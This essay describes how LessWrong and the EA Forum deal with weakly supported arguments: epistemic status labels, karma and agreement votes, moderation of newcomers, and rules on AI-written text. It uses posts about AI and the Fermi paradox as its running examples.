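LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) attract many arguments that rest on little evidence. On both forums, writers state how confident they are, readers vote, commenters link to earlier refutations, and moderators decide what appears on the front page or on the site at all. All four practices have been applied to posts about AI and the Fermi paradox.

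### Saying how sure you are

An epistemic status is a note at the head of a post saying how confident the author is and why. The practice began on personal websites. The blogger muflax (2011), in *Epistemic State*, wanted to show "whether I still believe something I have written". Muflax didn't want to delete old pages after a change of mind, but without a note, readers might think the pages still reflected muflax's views.

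Seven years later, Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed building such labels into LessWrong. A commenter described how their use had changed since then. Muflax had used a few fixed categories, such as "partially believed", which the essayist Gwern Branwen replaced with a scale of words that intelligence analysts use for probabilities. Scott Alexander then wrote his labels in free text, mostly to warn readers that a post was wildly speculative, and other rationalists used theirs to be witty. The commenter had stopped reading most of the labels.

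Raemon suggested a menu that would let writers label a post "exploratory", "my best guess" or "authoritative" and add a comment. One reason was a recent post that sounded much more confident than its author was. The author had explained that worrying about whether each sentence sounded modest enough made it harder to think. With a label, a writer can state the doubt once and then argue plainly.

Some members objected that a menu would lose nuance. The commenter who had traced the history replied that, although this was a drawback for writers, a menu would let readers compare and filter posts. Another member thought free-text labels made sense only to people who already knew the author's circle. Someone else thought good writers should make their confidence clear in the text itself.

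Writers still label speculation in their own words. The 2023 post about an AI that travels faster than light begins with the label "very speculative" and a warning that the idea is depressing if true. Readers can tell from the label how much confidence to expect, but not which step is weak. To find the weak step, they need the list of objections further down, where the writer separates doubts about the physics from doubts about whether humanity will build a hostile AI.

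### Votes and the front page

Readers' votes determine how prominent a post is. LessWrong's 2023 guide for new users advises people to vote up whatever they want to see more of. Votes count for more when they come from users whose own writing has earned many votes, or "karma", and anyone can cast a "strong" vote when they feel strongly about something.

A reader may find an argument interesting and still think it is wrong. LessWrong therefore introduced a second vote on comments, for agreement or disagreement, and the EA Forum copied it. According to the EA Forum's explanation, this vote doesn't affect a comment's position or its author's karma. When LessWrong's guide appeared, posts had no agreement vote, so a low score could mean that readers thought a post was false, badly written, or not worth more of their time.

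LessWrong also separates front-page posts from personal blog posts. Personal blog posts can be about almost anything, but the homepage leaves them out unless a reader asks for them. LessWrong's *1/9/2018 Update Frontpage Views* (2018) described personal blogs as a place for ideas that shouldn't be prominent for new users. Its examples were politics, discussion of the community itself, and calls to action that try to persuade rather than explain.

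A personal blog label does not indicate a post's quality. Raemon's proposal for epistemic statuses has the label and scored 50 points. The 2016 post about AIs that go insane and destroy themselves also has it, although the post is older than the personal blog system.

### Answering with a link

In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis linked to Grace's earlier article and said he was surprised not to find a similar discussion on LessWrong. He invited readers to downvote him and link to one if he had missed it. Yudkowsky replied that the post's claim was already the standard view. Lewis's post gave newcomers something to read on the subject, which Yudkowsky's reply did not, and at least seven later posts link to it.

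The faster-than-light post concedes Lewis's point, that an expanding AI would be visible, before making its own argument. Nobody had to explain this again, so the commenters could discuss whether the new physics made a difference. Through the discussion, one commenter realized they had misunderstood the Fermi paradox and thanked LessWrong for revealing the mistake.

A stock reply can also be wrong. The commenter who wanted a template for telling people that the paradox was already dissolved left that comment on the same post, whose writer objected that the paper by Sandberg and colleagues says only that there may be a filter somewhere, when the interesting question is what the filter is. This objection understates what the paper showed, but the writer was right that the question remains open. Anyone who pasted the same comment under every new post would repeat a mistake about the paper's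 findings.

### New users and rejected posts

In the spring of 2023, LessWrong had twice as much traffic as a year earlier, and many newcomers wanted to write about AI. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator compared the site to a university that has room for undergraduates and professors but doesn't admit everyone. In a draft explanation for people whose posts moderators rejected, the team said the site's core readings ran to over half a million words, so it was understandable that newcomers had missed something, but it didn't want their posts to bury more advanced work.

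The moderators had previously faced a choice between leaving weak posts to voters and blocking them. *LW moderation* (2023) sets out the arguments. Voting is more democratic and doesn't depend on a few people's judgment. But if a terrible post has a score of minus 20, many people have already wasted time reading it.

LessWrong's moderators decided to review every new user's first post or comment before it appears, and to display rejected ones on a separate page, usually with a reason. As LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, this lets readers check whether the moderators are being fair. It also spares newcomers from being voted down by a crowd. One reader who looked through the page found an article in Chinese, an open video message to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night, and respected the moderators more afterward.

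The moderators' standard reasons for rejecting posts include muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and elementary material about AI. The most relevant reason for the Fermi paradox is "Not addressing relevant prior discussion". A newcomer who proposes that AI killed all the aliens, without considering why the AI is invisible, could expect to be rejected for this. The moderators also use this reason when someone attacks a position without making clear who holds it. Lewis's 2012 post might have had trouble with that, since his readers struggled to name anyone who thought hostile AI was the filter.

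LessWrong's guide tells newcomers that they may question what most members believe, as long as they respond to the existing arguments, and that posts about AI are held to a higher standard. Moderators can also limit how often people post, and in 2023 they were preparing to automate this for users with very low or negative karma.

### Text written by language models

By late March 2025, LessWrong was receiving more and more posts that seemed to come from language models, so the moderators adopted a policy on AI text. It barred first-time writers from using any, but allowed established users to include it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. LessWrong asked these users to spend at least one minute per 50 words, as a rough guide, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could also put AI text in a labelled section that was collapsed by default.

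The policy normally requires an AI agent to have a human collaborator who vouches for the post. An agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve the chance of a good future for humanity.

The moderators revised the rest of the policy in 2026. They admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". The new rule applies to both groups. Text that an AI wrote or substantially edited must go in a marked block that names the model, though an author may use AI for research or light editing. Software scores the text outside these blocks for signs of AI writing and rejects the post if the score is too high.

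LessWrong gave a reason that applies even when AI text is accurate. Readers want to know what the writer thinks, and posting another's words means "misinforming your readers about your beliefs and mental models". If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to answer that they didn't write that sentence and aren't confident of it. This reason is especially strong for arguments about the Fermi paradox, because much of their evidence is one person's judgment of how likely a premise is, and a stated probability is worthless as evidence if nobody believes it.

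One moderator partly disagreed and wanted the blocks to look more like quotations. The moderator thought that anyone who posts a statement is vouching that it is interesting enough to read, whether or not it is their own opinion.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda dictates his drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He objected that the policy would have forced him to label several of his most popular posts as AI text, and that readers would have skipped them. The moderators replied that their software had given those posts a score of zero and that they had no objection to them. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that people are bad at judging whether they do, including many established users, though established users make the mistake less often than new ones.

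In the same year, LessWrong used these rules to reject an argument about the Fermi paradox, the submission about an AI that cripples industry to protect the environment. Its writer says at the start that they have no academic background, had the idea independently, and used Claude to help with research, structure and drafting, and they asked for rigorous criticism. The site's automatic notice said only that LessWrong doesn't accept work that a language model has generated, edited or helped to write. The rejection was based on how the text was produced, and would have been the same if the argument had been right.

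### Unfinished drafts

The EA Forum has tried to encourage people to publish ideas they are unsure about. Its staff proposed a "Draft Amnesty Day" in October 2022 and, according to the EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Day (2022)*, held the first one on 16 to 18 December. It has since become a week held about once a year. The organizers hoped people would share useful drafts that they might otherwise never finish.

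EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty* (2026) invites people to publish incomplete or uncertain posts with "reputational cover". A coloured tag marks these posts, and readers who want only polished work can hide them. If people wonder whether a draft is good enough, it tells them to publish it and let the votes decide. When someone asked whether posts that read like ChatGPT would be tolerated, the organizer said he expected readers to vote them down anyway, but that he was less likely than usual to move a weak post off the front page.

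One post with this tag is about the Great Filter. Its author argues that every advanced civilization will include people who want to end all life on their planet to prevent suffering, and that some of them will eventually have the means to do it. At the end, the author adds that an AI with better values than its makers might reach the same conclusion, and explains that this point didn't fit elsewhere. The author doesn't ask why such a machine would ignore life on other planets, a question a LessWrong reader had asked about a similar machine in 2012. This omission is easier to forgive because authors use the tag to warn that they haven't thought everything through and to invite readers to supply what is missing.

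### What the scores can tell us

The next table compares four arguments about AI and the silence that people submitted to LessWrong.

| Year | Argument | Score | Label or status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The filter is early, or AI is hard | 33 | None | The conclusion is too strong, because any explanation will be surprising |
| 2016 | Unstable AIs destroy their makers and themselves | 3 | Personal blog | Simple probes would outlast the AI |
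| 2023 | An AI faster than light leaves the first civilization with an empty sky | 5 | "Very speculative" | Life is probably rare |
| 2026 | AIs cripple industry to protect nature | None | Rejected | An automatic notice about AI text |

Readers seem to have liked the argument against AI as the filter and disliked the arguments for it. Alexander's 2014 essay, which doubted that hostile AI would be thorough enough, scored 16 points, which fits this pattern. Of the other posts that link to Lewis's, a 2012 discussion of the Drake equation scored 7, a 2018 post proposing a "Death in Damascus" solution to the Fermi paradox scored 14, and a 2022 argument that anthropic reasoning makes runaway global warming more likely scored 33.

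These scores are weak evidence of what the community thought, partly because the community changed. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and the site relaunched in late 2017. Few people were therefore there to vote on the 2016 post. The relaunched site also gives some users more powerful votes, so scores from 2014 and 2022 are not directly comparable, and a score of 5 might come from one or two readers.

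Some authors are also better known than others. Many readers already knew Armstrong and may have opened or trusted his post for that reason. Early votes can also influence later ones, because they affect how easy a post is to find. A post that loses points at the start may never reach the readers who would have liked it.

Even within one discussion, scores are a poor guide to the best argument. The highest-scoring comment on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* was Alexey Turchin's point about surviving probes, which deserved its 7 points. But another reader observed that, to explain the paradox, the AI would have to kill its makers and not spread, nearly every time anyone built one. That comment is the most complete short statement of the problem in the thread, yet it scored 1 point, while a remark that people exaggerate the likelihood of intelligent life scored 5.

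### Quality or familiarity?

The forums may be selecting good arguments, or just ones that sound like those their members already know. LessWrong's moderators worried about this in 2023. In the discussion of the site's new rules, one wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and saw an obvious risk of groupthink. But much of the criticism they received was poorly thought out or repeated old debates. A member suggested distinguishing people who challenge the community's basic assumptions, which is valuable, from people who repeat an objection that others have spent hundreds of hours answering.

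That distinction is sensible, but insiders decide which objections have been answered, and half a million words is a lot to read before disagreeing. In the same discussion, members disagreed about a popular guide to good argument whose author had barred several critics from commenting on it. One member argued that the more critics are barred from discussing a set of rules, the less reason there is to think the rules are good. A moderator agreed that everyone should be able to comment on any official version.

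Newcomers have complained too. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, an August 2023 post on the EA Forum, someone whose submission LessWrong had rejected suspected an echo chamber. A reply said the thoughts in the rejected submission seemed scattered. Both could be right, since a community can be closed to outsiders and still judge a particular post correctly.

The best evidence that familiarity matters is the moderators' admission in 2026 that for about a year they had applied the same rule strictly to strangers and loosely to people they knew. Armstrong's 33 points are weaker evidence of the same thing. His post neatly stated an argument that LessWrong readers already knew, while the less familiar ideas of 2016 and 2023 did much worse. However, those ideas were also weaker arguments, and the post about global warming did as well as Armstrong's, though few readers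 can have expected its conclusion.

The best evidence for the quality of LessWrong's discussion is that its members rejected an argument that would have helped their own cause. Many of them consider AI the greatest danger to humanity, yet years before academics began to publish the claim that AI had already killed everyone else in the galaxy, LessWrong members were refuting it. A LessWrong moderator could rightly have rejected Bailey's or Garrett's paper for ignoring prior discussion.

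A rule that favours people who know the earlier arguments works well here because those arguments are good. It would work badly if the standard answer were mistaken, since the people most likely to notice the mistake are often those who never learned that answer. The page of rejected posts offers some protection against this only if people read it.
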